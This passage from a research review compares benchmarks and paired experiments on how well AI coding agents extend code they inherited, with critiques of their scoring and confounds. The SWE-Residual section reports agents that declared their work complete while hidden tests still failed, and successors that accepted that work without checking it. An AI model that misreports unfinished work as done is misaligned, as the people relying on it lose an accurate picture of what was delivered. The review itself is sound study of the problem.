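One way to remove inherited problems is to give the agent a correct reference solution to all the earlier steps and ask only for the next one. Zeng and colleagues plan to add this comparison. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) already includes it, with 26 tasks and 227 rounds of requests. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 78.9% of rounds when it started each one from the reference solution. When it continued with its own code, it scored 44.0%. For most of the 13 agents, the difference was between 22 and 40 points.

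This overstates the harm from inherited code, because Shen and colleagues score the two conditions differently. When an agent works on its own code, an attempt ends at the first failed round, and all later rounds count as failures. The agent gets credit for a round if any of four attempts reaches and passes it. For example, suppose an agent passes 79% of rounds whatever code it starts from, and a task has nine rounds, which is about the average. If the agent can never solve the other 21%, every attempt stops at the same round, and its expected score on its own code is about 37%. If its failures are random, one of the four attempts usually gets past them, and the expected score is about 74%.

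The observed 44.0% lies between the two, so hard rounds could explain the whole gap even if the agent's own code did no harm. Letting attempts continue after a failure, or counting only rounds that the agent reached in both conditions, would make the comparison fairer. Even then, a reference solution has fewer bugs than the agent's code and usually a better structure. Separating the effects of bugs and structure requires paired designs that hold the code's behaviour fixed.

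### Do erosion and verbosity predict later trouble?

Orlanski and colleagues tested how well the state of the code at one checkpoint predicts what happens at the next. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure at one checkpoint | Correlation with passing the next | Correlation with the cost of the next |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
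| Share of duplicated code | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Highest complexity of any function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion is practically useless for predicting whether the agent will pass the next checkpoint. It is weakly related to how much the agent spends there, accounting for about 3% of the variation (0.167²), compared with 25% for the number of lines. Changing the cutoff or the weight given to length made little difference. This matches the earlier findings on static measures, where a line count often did as well as a more elaborate score.

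The test has limits. Agents already fail most checkpoints under the strict standard, so bad structure can't lower the pass rate much further. Simple correlations also don't separate the effect of the code from differences between models and between problems. For example, if an expensive model wrote tidy programs, tidy code would look expensive to extend. The longest problem has only eight checkpoints, which may be too few for tangled code to become a serious obstacle.

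Kadam's correlation of −0.97 seems to contradict this, but it compares different models with each other. A model that is good at programming will tend to write well-organised functions and also solve more tasks, even if the organisation doesn't help it solve them.

The prompting experiment comes closer to a causal test, because the same models worked on the same problems with less eroded code. Erosion fell by up to 57%, but the agents solved no more checkpoints than they did without the anti-slop prompt. If tangled functions were the main reason for failure, the solve rate should have gone up. But the prompt also told agents to leave out unusual error checks, and some hidden tests check how a program handles errors, so the prompt may have caused new failures that hid a benefit from cleaner code.

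## Replaying the history of real projects

Benchmark designers can take requests from a real project's history instead of inventing them. They pick a start version and a later end version, and derive requirements from the differences between the two. The agent starts from the old code and works through these requirements in rounds, and the end version's tests measure its progress. For example, if the shop's repository shows that support for Norway was added in March and the new express rates in June, an agent can start from February's code and make both changes.

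### SWE-CI

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, built 100 tasks this way from 68 Python projects. The start and end versions are on average 233 days and 71 commits (recorded changes) apart, and the project's developers changed at least 500 lines of source code in between. The agent itself doesn't work for 233 days. CI stands for continuous integration, the practice of testing a project automatically after every change, and each task imitates it with a loop:

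1. A program runs the end version's tests on the current code and lists the ones that fail.
2. An "architect" agent reads the failing tests and the code, then writes down at most five urgent requirements. It describes the behaviour it wants and leaves the implementation open.
3. A "programmer" agent edits the code to meet those requirements.
4. The loop repeats until all the tests pass, for at most 20 rounds.

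The same model normally plays both architect and programmer. Both agents can read the tests but not run them, so the programmer learns of a mistake only when the architect reports it in the next round.

The agents work toward a fixed end version rather than replaying the 71 commits one by one, and the architect can see every failing test from the first round. A task is therefore more like one large job that the agents divide up themselves than a stream of unexpected requests, although they have to build on their own code from earlier rounds.

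### How EvoScore weighs the rounds

Chen and colleagues first convert the number of passing tests, n, into a progress score a for the code c after each round:

a(c) = (n(c) − n(start)) / (n(end) − n(start)), if c passes at least as many tests as the start version

a(c) = (n(c) − n(start)) / n(start), if it passes fewer

A score of 1 means that the agents have closed the whole gap, and −1 means that they have broken every test that used to pass. EvoScore is a weighted average over the N rounds:

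EvoScore = (sum over i of γ^i · a(c_i)) / (sum over i of γ^i)

Here γ is at least 1, so later rounds count more, because they show the consequences of earlier design decisions. The discount in the earlier definition of maintainability instead gave distant costs less weight.

Suppose the start version passes 100 tests and the end version 150. Two invented runs of four rounds go like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
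|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast start: tests passed | 140 | 135 | 130 | 125 |
| Fast start: progress | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Slow start: tests passed | 110 | 125 | 135 | 140 |
| Slow start: progress | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

With γ = 1, EvoScore is the plain average, and the fast start wins by 0.65 to 0.55. With γ = 2, the four rounds have weights of 2, 4, 8 and 16:

fast start = (2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.7 + 8 × 0.6 + 16 × 0.5) / 30 = 0.57

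slow start = (2 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.7 + 16 × 0.8) / 30 = 0.69

The order flips at a γ of about 1.32, so the choice of γ can decide which agent looks better at maintenance. In the study, models from MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek dropped in the rankings as γ increased, while those from Kimi, GLM and Qwen rose.

EvoScore also rewards coding ability. An agent that closes the whole gap in the first round gets a perfect result without having to extend its own code. A weaker agent might write code that is easier to extend and still score lower because it solves fewer problems. In the study, most of the progress came in the first four rounds, and the EvoScore ranking largely matched the ranking by number of tasks fully solved, so the weighting adds little to a simple count.

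### What SWE-CI found

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight providers. The Claude Opus models led throughout, and GLM-5 also did well, but most models fully solved fewer than half of the tasks. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same provider, with the largest gains among models released in 2026. Current models are much stronger and would probably do considerably better.

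The study also reports a zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which the agents never broke a passing test. It was below 0.25 for most models, and only two Claude Opus models exceeded 0.5. The standard is strict because even a small risk per round adds up over 20 rounds. Strong models tend to finish early, so part of their advantage may come from having fewer chances to break something. A regression also isn't necessarily permanent, because the agents may repair it in a later round, according to the dataset's web page, Skylenage's *SWE-CI*.

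On the tasks they solved, all 20 models did worse than the human developers on the Maintainability Index, although 15 did better on Pylint, a tool that mostly checks style. The models also changed fewer lines. Chen and colleagues conclude that the developers used the extra lines to improve the code's structure. That may be partly true, but the developers also made changes that no test required, and the models could pass without them.

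### Building milestones from commits

*SWE-Milestone*, which first appeared under the name EvoClaw, replays history in smaller pieces. Single commits make poor tasks because many only correct a typo, while a whole release can combine hundreds of changes. The benchmark therefore groups commits into milestones, each with one coherent purpose. AI agents do most of the grouping:

1. They look for "seed" commits that begin a new line of development, such as the commit that first gives the shop a table of rates.
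2. They add related commits to each seed, using shared files, dates and linked discussions.
3. They work out which milestones depend on others. Express rates by country, for instance, might need the table to exist.
4. They split milestones that are too large and merge those that are too small.
5. They rebuild the code for each milestone and run its tests, which often reveals a missing dependency.

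The result is 98 milestones from seven projects in five programming languages, with an average reference solution of 570 lines. The agent works in the same repository throughout, and each milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted the milestones it depends on. *EvoArena* (2026) builds similar chains, including a four-milestone chain from the web library aiohttp.

The main score gives partial credit. Recall is the share of required new tests that the agent gets to pass. Precision is

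precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

and the score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Suppose a milestone requires 17 new tests, and the agent fixes 12 of them and breaks 8 old ones. Recall is 0.71, precision is 0.62 and the score is 0.66. If one faulty import breaks 100 old tests instead, the score falls to 0.20. Such accidents are easy to have, because an average milestone comes with 6,218 tests of existing behaviour and only 17 of new behaviour.

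### From over 80% to 38%

When agents received each milestone separately, with the project's real code as the starting point, frontier models scored over 80%. When they worked through the milestones in sequence on their own code, the best score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The largest drop was in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 93.2% to 21.1%. These scores are averages that include partial credit, though people sometimes quote them as pass rates. Gemini 3 Pro fully completed the largest share of milestones, 13.37%.

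The specifications and tests were the same in both conditions, so the milestones were solvable. When agents worked through the milestones in sequence, they kept adding new features at a nearly constant rate but broke old behaviour faster than they repaired it. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had 56% recall and 38% precision.

The scoring probably exaggerates the fall. The project's real history determines which old tests should pass, so a bug the agent never fixes can lower its score at every later milestone. In an analysis of Opus 4.6, ordinary logic errors accounted for about 57% of the events in these chains of failures. In 17% of the events, such an error had stopped later tests from running. The paper describes the accumulated damage as technical debt, but much of it is unfixed bugs, many of which more thorough testing might have caught early.

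In a blog post on *EvoClaw*, Deng and Chen go further and argue that even the strongest agent would not finish a project if given more rounds, because its score would level off at about 45%. They base this on a fitted curve, y = *a*(1 − e^(−bx)), which has a ceiling, *a*, regardless of the data. There is good evidence that progress slows, but with only 9 to 23 milestones per project, the evidence for a permanent ceiling is weak. All the models tested are also several generations old.

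### Are later tasks harder, or is the inherited code worse?

The scores in a chain might also fall because the later requests are harder. *ChainSWE* tests this by giving agents each bug twice, once in code with the developers' own fixes for all earlier bugs and once in the code the agent has produced so far. It also lets the agent continue after a failure, which avoids the main flaw in EvoCode-Bench's comparison. The table shows the share of bugs fixed in chains of three, averaged over three ways of managing the agent's context:

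| Bug | GPT-5.5, developers' code | GPT-5.5, own code | Claude Opus 4.7, developers' code | Claude Opus 4.7, own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61.2% | 62.5% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Second | 70.4% | 40.5% | 68.0% | 38.0% |
| Third | 75.9% | 28.2% | 72.0% | 24.0% |

When the agent started from the developers' code, the later bugs were, if anything, easier. Across all seven models, the success rate per bug fell from 58.9% to 36.5% when agents worked on their own code. Letting an agent keep its earlier conversation raised the average only to 36.9%. This is strong evidence that something in the inherited code causes later failures.

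Most of the harm seems to come from chains in which an earlier bug is still partly unfixed. In the same results, the share of chains in which the agent fixed every bug fell only from 20.0% to 17.0%. The agent also built on its own patches in those chains, but all of those patches had passed their tests. If working but badly structured patches were the main problem, that share should have fallen much more. Three bug fixes are too few to show whether poor structure would start to matter over a longer period.

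The errors that the researchers could trace to a shared file fit this explanation. In these cases, earlier patches that changed too little outnumbered those that changed too much by about nine to one. In a chain from the medical-imaging library MONAI, the developers' fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the issue. A later test failed even though the agent had edited the right file correctly.

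### Whole releases in one step

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) uses all the changes between two versions of a project as a single task, the larger unit that SWE-Milestone rejects. In each of its 48 tasks, the agent gets the project's release notes, with the text of any linked discussions, and must implement those changes. The reference solutions change about 21 files on average. GPT-5.2 solved 22.9% of these tasks, compared with 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

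The paper names GPT-5.4 as the best model, with 25%, but its results table lists GLM-4.7 at 39.6%. That same model scored only 4.2% with a different agent program, so the choice of program had a large effect. With only 48 tasks, the confidence interval around 25% runs from about 15% to 39%.

SWE-EVO is a useful test of large changes, but it is a weak test of maintainability because the agent never has to return to its own finished work. Difficulty mostly rises with the size of the task. On average, the tasks that no model solved combined about 15 of the project's original patches, and the tasks in the easiest group combined fewer than two.

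### Models may remember the history

All of these projects are public, so their later versions may be in models' training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. A model may also have memorized which requests come next, which is an additional problem for measuring maintainability. If it was trained on the Norway request, it may choose the table of rates for that reason and look better at design than it would on an unfamiliar project.

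*SWE-Milestone* acknowledges the risk of contamination but argues that large differences between models suggest a limited effect on their ranking. This argument is weak because some models may have memorised more than others. Comparing the same model's isolated and sequential scores is safer, but contamination could still distort the result. A memorised patch fits the developers' code better than it fits code the agent has already changed, so memorisation could raise the isolated score more than the sequential one and widen the gap.

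SWE-CI draws on many less famous projects, which should reduce the risk that a model has memorized their code, and Le and colleagues block internet access so that agents can't look up the answer. Private repositories, or commits made after a model's training data ends, are the most reliable remedy. But new commits only work until a later model is trained on them, and collecting a 233-day history of them means waiting 233 days.

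### Requirements that reveal the design

A test for the shop might begin with this line:

```python
from shipping import RATES
```

An agent that reads the test knows that the developers stored the rates in a table, and it has to do the same to pass. Both SWE-CI agents can read such tests. In SWE-Milestone, an AI agent turned the developers' patches into specifications, and people then checked the specifications for leaked implementation details. In both benchmarks, the agent may be given a design decision that the benchmark should be testing.

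Hiding these details creates the opposite problem, as in the pylint task, where the hidden tests required a function that the issue never mentioned. In a chain, the missing detail may belong to an earlier task. *ChainSWE* reports that some later tests depend on requirements that nobody could infer from the earlier issues. The MONAI failure may be an example, because the issue named only two files. Testing only a program's external behavior, as SlopCodeBench does, avoids both problems, but most tests in real projects call internal functions directly.

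### Other people's early decisions, and only one future

The starting versions in SWE-CI come from projects that people had maintained for at least three years. By then, people had already made the most consequential decisions, such as how to divide the program into modules. A good human design may help a careless agent get through 20 rounds, so these benchmarks probably understate the problems an agent would create in a project it started itself. But many agents work on code that people began, and a human-built starting point is realistic for those cases.

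A replay also tests the code against only one sequence of requests, so replaying a single project gives weak evidence of how its code would have handled different ones. Across 68 projects, the requests are a sample of what users and developers want, which is better than a list that one researcher made up.

The sample is still selective. To make the tests run reliably, Chen and colleagues used only periods in which a project's dependencies stayed the same. This excludes library upgrades, which are a routine part of maintenance. SWE-Milestone leaves out commits unconnected to other changes in the code. The original design also influenced which requests developers carried out, since they tend to postpone changes that their code makes difficult. An agent whose design would have made one of those changes easy gets no credit for it. Adding requests that a project received but never fulfilled would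 help, although someone would have to write the tests for them.

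## Paired experiments that isolate the effect of inherited code

The ChainSWE results show that something in the code agents leave behind makes later bugs harder to fix, but they leave open what it is. Paired experiments look for the answer by running the same later task from two starting codebases. The request, the agent and the tests stay the same, and the codebases differ only in who wrote the earlier change. In the shop's case, one copy of the repository would contain the developers' table of rates and the other an agent's copied rules, and the same agent would then add Norway to each. The average difference in success is the cost of the inherited code:

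difference = share of tasks solved from agent-written code − share solved from the developers' code

Suppose an agent tries 100 later tasks from both starting points. It solves 50 from both, 35 from neither, 10 only from the developers' code and 5 only from the agent-written code. Its success rate is 55% from the agent-written code and 60% from the developers' code, and the difference of −5 points comes entirely from the 15 tasks where the results disagree. Some disagreements would appear even if the codebases were identical, because an agent rarely works the same way twice.

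A negative difference can come from inherited test failures or from code that works but is hard to change. A reward for better structure would help only if hard-to-change code accounts for a substantial part of the difference.

### Splitting one benchmark task into two

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* presents CodeThread, a method for making such pairs out of ordinary benchmark tasks:

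1. The researchers take a task from a benchmark such as SWE-bench and find the functions that the fix has to change. They delete the bodies of these functions and keep only the names and parameters.
2. A language model describes what the deleted code did, including its inputs, outputs, errors and edge cases, and lists the steps for implementing it.
3. An agent writes the functions again from this description.
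4. A filter keeps the agent's version only if it passes all the pass-to-pass tests, which shows that the old behaviour is back. It must also fail all the fail-to-pass tests, which shows that the agent hasn't fixed the issue in advance.
5. The agent then tackles the original issue twice, once on the developers' functions (human-then-agent) and once on the rewritten ones (agent-then-agent).

The filter makes the comparison fairer, because both versions pass the same tests before the later task begins. But it also discards any rewrite that improves on the original by avoiding the bug, which probably makes agent code look a little worse than it is. After filtering, 186 to 233 of the 441 usable SWE-bench Verified tasks remained, depending on the model. The agent also gets fixed function names and a list of steps, so it never decides how to divide up a program.

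The researchers started from 1,377 tasks in four benchmarks and ran Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. For the main comparison, they used the 406 tasks on which all four models' rewrites passed the filter. The table shows the change in resolve rate, in percentage points, when the agent worked on agent-written instead of human-written functions.

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
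|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Averaged over all tasks and models, the drop is about 5.5 points. Agent-written code did as well as or better than human code in four of the 16 comparisons, but three of these are on the two smallest benchmarks. FeatBench, which consists of feature requests, contributed only 16 tasks, so its 12.5-point drop comes from two of them. Each difference on SWE-bench Multilingual comes from a single task. The drops on SWE-Bench Pro have stronger support because that benchmark supplied well over half of the tasks. Across benchmarks, the average drop was largest for refactoring (8.2 points) and smallest for bug fixes (4.1 points).

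### What predicted failure on agent-written code

Across tasks that passed the filter for at least one model, the two versions led to different results in 454 pairs. The agent succeeded only on the human code in 64% of these pairs and only on the agent code in the other 36%. Each condition ran once, and CodeThread doesn't compare two runs from identical code, so it is unclear how many of these disagreements are due to chance. However, chance alone should produce a roughly even split, and this one is clearly uneven.

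The researchers fitted a logistic regression to 405 of the pairs, 262 solved only from human code and 143 only from agent code. The regression estimates how each feature changes the odds that only the human version worked. For four static measures of the rewritten functions (cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and logical lines), the odds ratios were between 0.92 and 1.03, where 1 means no association.

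The clearest sign of trouble in the code itself was a change in how it checked input or handled errors. When the agent's version differed from the human version in this respect, the odds that the human version would win a disagreement were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). If the human version would otherwise win 60% of disagreements, this raises its share to 73%. An AI judge labeled the differences. A human check confirmed 48 of 50 labels, and a second AI judge gave similar results.

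Two other features were significant, though neither describes the inherited code. The human version won more often on easier tasks and when the agent's later patch was longer on the agent-written code. A longer patch may be a result of the difficulty rather than its cause. Together, the features explained only a small part of the variation.

One example is the C function `clusterManagerMoveSlot`. The developers' version returns zero when a call fails, so its caller can react. If the error message contains certain keywords, the agent's version prints the message and carries on. Both versions pass the existing tests, but the later patch leaves the agent's error handling in place, and a test of the new behaviour fails. This is closer to an undetected bug than to poor structure.

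The AI judge also looked at the 262 pairs that the agent solved only from human code. In 54 of them, it traced the failing test to a change in input checks or other behaviour. Without those 54, the human version would still lead by 208 to 143, a little over half of the original gap. The researchers did not identify the cause of the remaining gap, so code structure could still have a real effect.

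### Three changes in a row

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* introduces SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 episodes from 50 Python repositories. Each episode has three requests taken in order from the project's history. The agent does the second and third requests twice, once starting from the developers' patches for the earlier requests and once starting from its own. Each request starts in a fresh session, so only the code carries over.

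The researchers replayed the developers' patches and confirmed that the tests for earlier requests kept passing, except for a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails in the agent's version, the agent's work is at fault, not a conflict between the requests. They tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for a total of 1,996 pairs.

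One case comes from python-unidiff, a library that reads diffs, the text files that list the changes between two versions of a file. The first request was for a helper called `from_string`. The developers wrapped the text so that it behaves like an open file:

```python
return cls(StringIO(data))
```

Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash split the text into lines instead:

```python
return cls(diff.splitlines())
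```

`splitlines()` removes line endings that reading from a file keeps, which is easy to miss. Reading the text `"a\nb\n"` like a file gives `"a\n"` and `"b\n"`, while `splitlines()` gives `"a"` and `"b"`. The agent's solution used `splitlines()` and failed the hidden tests. The next request was to let the class accept text directly. When the agent started from the developers' code, it used `StringIO` and passed, but when it started from its own code, it copied the `splitlines()` call from its earlier solution and failed again.

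Such cases dominate the results. The table shows the difference between starting from the agent's own code and starting from the developers' code, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. In the right-hand column, a request counts as solved only if all tests of earlier requests also pass.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
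| All | 1,996 | −5.6 (−7.2 to −4.1) | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 (−9.7 to −5.6) | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 (−4.0 to +1.1) | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
| Passes them, and new task not already solved | 619 | −1.1 (−3.8 to +1.6) | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

The overall loss is very unlikely to be due to chance. All ten combinations of system and model did worse on their own code, and the loss on the new task grew from 4.0 points at the second request to 7.2 at the third. SWE-Maintain also has the check that CodeThread lacks, because both runs of the first request start from identical code. The difference on that request was only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction.

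In 68% of the pairs, the agent's starting code already failed earlier tests, though not always because of a bug in the usual sense. In 28% of these failures, the code lacked a feature because the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding request. In another 26%, the tests used names or parameters that the agent's version didn't have. The median instruction was only 24 words long, so some agents may have chosen reasonable names that didn't match the tests. But mismatched names can't explain the whole loss, because the agents still solved 4.4 points fewer new tasks when the researchers counted only cases where the code ran and gave wrong results.

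The researchers conclude that agent-written code that passes all earlier tests is as good a starting point as the developers' code. The 619 clean starts give this qualified support. On the stricter standard, which also requires earlier tests to pass, the estimate is +2.7 points and the interval rules out a disadvantage of more than half a point. On the new task alone, the estimate is −1.1 and the interval allows a loss of up to 3.8 points. The estimates differ because agents working from the developers' code more often solved the new task while breaking an earlier test.

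There was also little sign that agents needed extra effort to work from their own code. On the 325 requests solved from both starting points and with all earlier tests passing, agents used about 3% more tokens on their own code, and the interval included zero. An exploratory comparison with the clean starts gave some evidence that well-placed changes help later work. When an agent's earlier change had already touched functions that the next request needed, the agent was more likely to succeed from its own code but not from the clean start, and it used fewer tokens. However, an agent can't know in advance which functions later requests will need.

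Code that passes its tests can still be a poor foundation for later work. In a library that reads schedules, the agent had to make the code work under Python 3. The developers defined the missing name `xrange` once for the whole module, while the agent replaced it only where the current task used it. Both versions passed two rounds of tests. Later code from the project then relied on the shared definition, and 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version with an undefined name. The agent's fix made the library harder to maintain, although the later code was written to fit the developers' version.

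### Why agents leave inherited mistakes in place

When SWE-Maintain's agents started from code that failed earlier tests, only 1.9% of requests ended with every test passing. The agents could not see the hidden tests, and nobody asked them to look for old mistakes. But agents often leave mistakes in place even when the request includes fixing them.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, studied this by having one agent take over another's failed attempt at the same task. They collected 198 states in which the earlier agent had reported its work as complete but hidden tests still failed. The next agent received the original request and the existing files but was not told about the earlier attempt. The tasks came from DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, whose tasks require the agent to operate a whole computer through the command line.

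All five models did much worse when they continued someone else's earlier attempt at a task than when they started the same task from scratch. Scores fell by 20.6 to 53.5 points on DeepSWE and by 20.6 to 34.9 points on Terminal-Bench. Gemini-3.8-Flash solved 72.2% of the DeepSWE tasks from scratch but only 20.0% from the earlier attempts, although the typical attempt already passed 98.4% of the tests. GLM-5.3-Flash beat Qwen-3.8-Flash by 17.8 points from scratch but lost to it by 15.2 points when both continued earlier attempts.

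Li and colleagues call the pattern "acceptance bias", meaning that agents treat the existing work as a guide to what remains instead of checking it against the request. On DeepSWE, 59 to 88% of failed runs ended with the same tests failing as at the start. In only 7 to 15% of runs did agents edit files that the earlier attempt had wrongly left alone, compared with 41 to 48% when they started from scratch. In one task, Gemini-3.8-Flash inspected an encryption package, ran its tests and submitted it without changing any files. Eleven hidden tests still failed, although the same model had passed all of them when it started from scratch.

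The setup makes such mistakes hard to notice. The earlier agent had checked its work and believed it was finished, and a cautious developer might also hesitate to rewrite a colleague's unsaved changes. Asking the agent to check the existing work first might help, but the study did not test this. The study also measures how well agents finish a task, not how well they extend finished code. Still, it offers a plausible explanation for the low repair rate in SWE-Maintain. *Handoff Debt* (2026) uses a related design that keeps the code and the successor fixed and varies only the information that comes with interrupted work, which can show whether better notes would help.

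### Longer histories, with and without mistakes

In a sequence of three requests, an agent starts the last one having inherited only two of its own changes, and poor structure may take longer to cause trouble. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) built chains of 20 requests from 140 Python repositories and ran a paired comparison after requests 4, 9 and 14. At each point, a model attempted the next request eight times from its own code and eight times from the developers' code.

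SWE-Maintain lets agents make mistakes and then selects the starting points that have none. In this comparison, the model instead retried each earlier request until its code passed the hidden tests, so both sides began the next request with working code.

Across 11 models, the gap ranged from −3.6 to +0.8 points, averaging about −1. It was statistically significant only for Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. The gap did not clearly grow with the length of the history. For the five models tested first, the gaps after 14 requests ranged from −3.3 to +2.8 points, but the confidence intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate increase.

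This is the best evidence so far that working agent code is nearly as easy for agents to extend as human code, and it covers much newer models than CodeThread. But the requests were easy for these models. Depending on the model, all 16 attempts succeeded at 72 to 91% of the comparison points. At those points, agents could still have used more tokens on messier code without failing.

Cuadron and Gupta also removed 14 chains after looking at the results. In each, a model had failed a hidden test when it started from its own code but passed it when it started from the developers' code, and they concluded that the test assumed details of the developers' implementation. They may well be right, but we would expect the same pattern if agent code were harder to build on. Retrying didn't always produce working code, and the paper lists 40 to 64 of the 140 repositories, depending on the model, as never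 certified.

Inherited agent code did far more harm when it contained undetected mistakes than when it worked. In a separate comparison, three models attempted the same requests starting from the developers' code and from agent code that had failed the hidden tests for the preceding request. The table shows how often they failed the new request's own tests.

| Model | From the developers' code | From code with an undetected mistake |
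|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The interval for Fable 5 includes zero, but the other two differences are clear. Fixing the mistake seems to remove the harm. When models fixed a mistake after being told that verification had failed, they failed the next request no more often than on code that had been correct from the start. They probably fixed the easier mistakes, so this comparison is less reliable than the one in the table.

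### Why the estimates differ

CodeThread finds a drop of about 5.5 points on code that passes its tests, while SWE-Maintain and BOBA find little or none. The studies differ in several ways that could each explain part of the gap between their results.

| | CodeThread | SWE-Maintain, clean starts | BOBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent changes inherited | 1 | 1 or 2 | 4, 9 or 14 |
| Size of the developers' changes | 6.3 functions in 3.3 files for the later task (average) | 17 lines in one file (median) | 73 lines in three files (median) |
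| How broken code is excluded | Drop rewrites that fail existing tests | Select clean starts afterwards | Retry until tests pass |
| Runs per starting point | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Average difference | −5.5 | +2.7, or −1.1 on the new task alone | About −1 |

Task size and overlap are one likely reason. In CodeThread, the later task changes functions that the agent has just written. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later requests don't depend on the earlier ones, so even terrible code might not make them harder. Within CodeThread, the average drop was 6.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which has larger changes, and 3.8 on SWE-bench Verified. This is consistent with the drop growing with the size of the change, although the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

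The strength of the tests probably matters just as much. CodeThread's existing tests can miss changes in error handling, so any later harm from those changes is attributed to working code. Stronger tests would have caught the changes earlier and counted the code as broken. Some of CodeThread's 5.5 points therefore come from the same kind of undetected mistake that causes most of the loss in SWE-Maintain. The developers' version also has an advantage because the developers wrote the later tests to fit it.

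Selection works in the opposite direction in SWE-Maintain. Only about a third of its starting points were clean, and those came from easier episodes. Even when agents started from the developers' code, they fully solved 54% of the requests in the clean group and only 24% in the rest. If agents write their worst code on hard tasks, the clean comparison excludes much of it. Removing broken code can also hide the effects of structure. Suppose an agent copies the country rule in its first change, then misses one of the copies when it adds Norway in its second. The third request starts from code with an inherited failure, so the clean comparison excludes it, even though poor structure led to the failure.

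Another difference is that CodeThread used older models, and newer ones may write better code or cope better with bad code. But the gap in BOBA was larger for Claude Opus 5 than for the weaker GPT-5.6, so its results don't show a simple trend. The number of steps can't explain the disagreement either, because the largest drop comes from the shortest history.

Together, the studies make it likely that undetected mistakes cause most of the harm that agents' code does to later agents. Code that works probably lowers their success rate by a few percentage points at most over short histories. The evidence is much weaker for large changes and for designs that an agent chose from the start of a project. All of these gaps are far smaller than the ones Shen and colleagues found when they scored agents' own code more strictly.

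### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would first make sure that the two starting codebases behave alike. Researchers could run both on thousands of generated inputs and compare the results, including errors. Where the results differ, they would repair the agent's version to keep difficult cases in the sample, restructuring it as little as possible. In CodeThread's example, they would correct the error handling in `clusterManagerMoveSlot` before the later task began.

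The later requests should come from someone who has seen neither version, and the tests should check only what a user of the program can observe. The requests also need to be large and repeatedly change the same parts of the code, as when a shop keeps adding countries, carriers and kinds of delivery. Starting from an empty repository would let the agent make the early design decisions that matter most.

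Within each pair, the later agent, its budget and its instructions would stay the same, and the agent would run several times from each starting point. Some pairs should use identical code on both sides to measure how much results vary by chance. Others should include a version that researchers have deliberately made hard to change. If the experiment can't detect that known difference, finding no effect for agent-written code is only weak evidence that there is none. The experiment also has to measure effort as well as success, because in Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment agents used fewer tokens on cleaner code but didn't have a higher pass rate.

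Ten or more requests after the first change would give poor structure time to cause problems. The number of pairs needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect, and the resources required rise quickly with the length of the history.

In all the studies here, the later maintainer was an AI agent. Code that agents extend easily could still be hard for people to extend, and only trials with human developers can measure that.

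## Human maintainers and the later record of real projects

A trial with human maintainers can follow the same plan as the paired experiments. One developer writes a change, a second builds on it, and researchers measure how hard the second job is. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial with 151 participants, about 95% of them professional developers.

### One developer builds, another extends

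The participants worked on RecipeFinder, a Java web application of about 2,000 lines that the researchers had deliberately made somewhat messy. In the first phase, developers added a filter for the total time a recipe takes. They produced 39 working solutions with AI assistants and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and added a filter for cost per serving, without using AI.

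| Second-phase outcome | Starting from AI-assisted code | Starting from code written without AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 minutes (−90 to +38) |
| Average CodeHealth, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |
| Average perceived productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) |

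None of the differences is statistically significant. For completion time, the interval runs from 52% faster to 22% slower, so the trial is good evidence against a very large slowdown but doesn't rule out a moderate one. Borg and colleagues had planned for 128 developers in the second phase but had 75, so they could reliably detect only fairly large effects.

The inherited code also explained little of the time people spent. Many participants struggled to set up Java, and almost half of all participants took breaks, so the researchers often had to rely on participants' own estimates of their time. The instructions didn't say how much cleanup to do. One developer spent about 13 hours on the second task, while another thought the actual code changes had taken less than five minutes.

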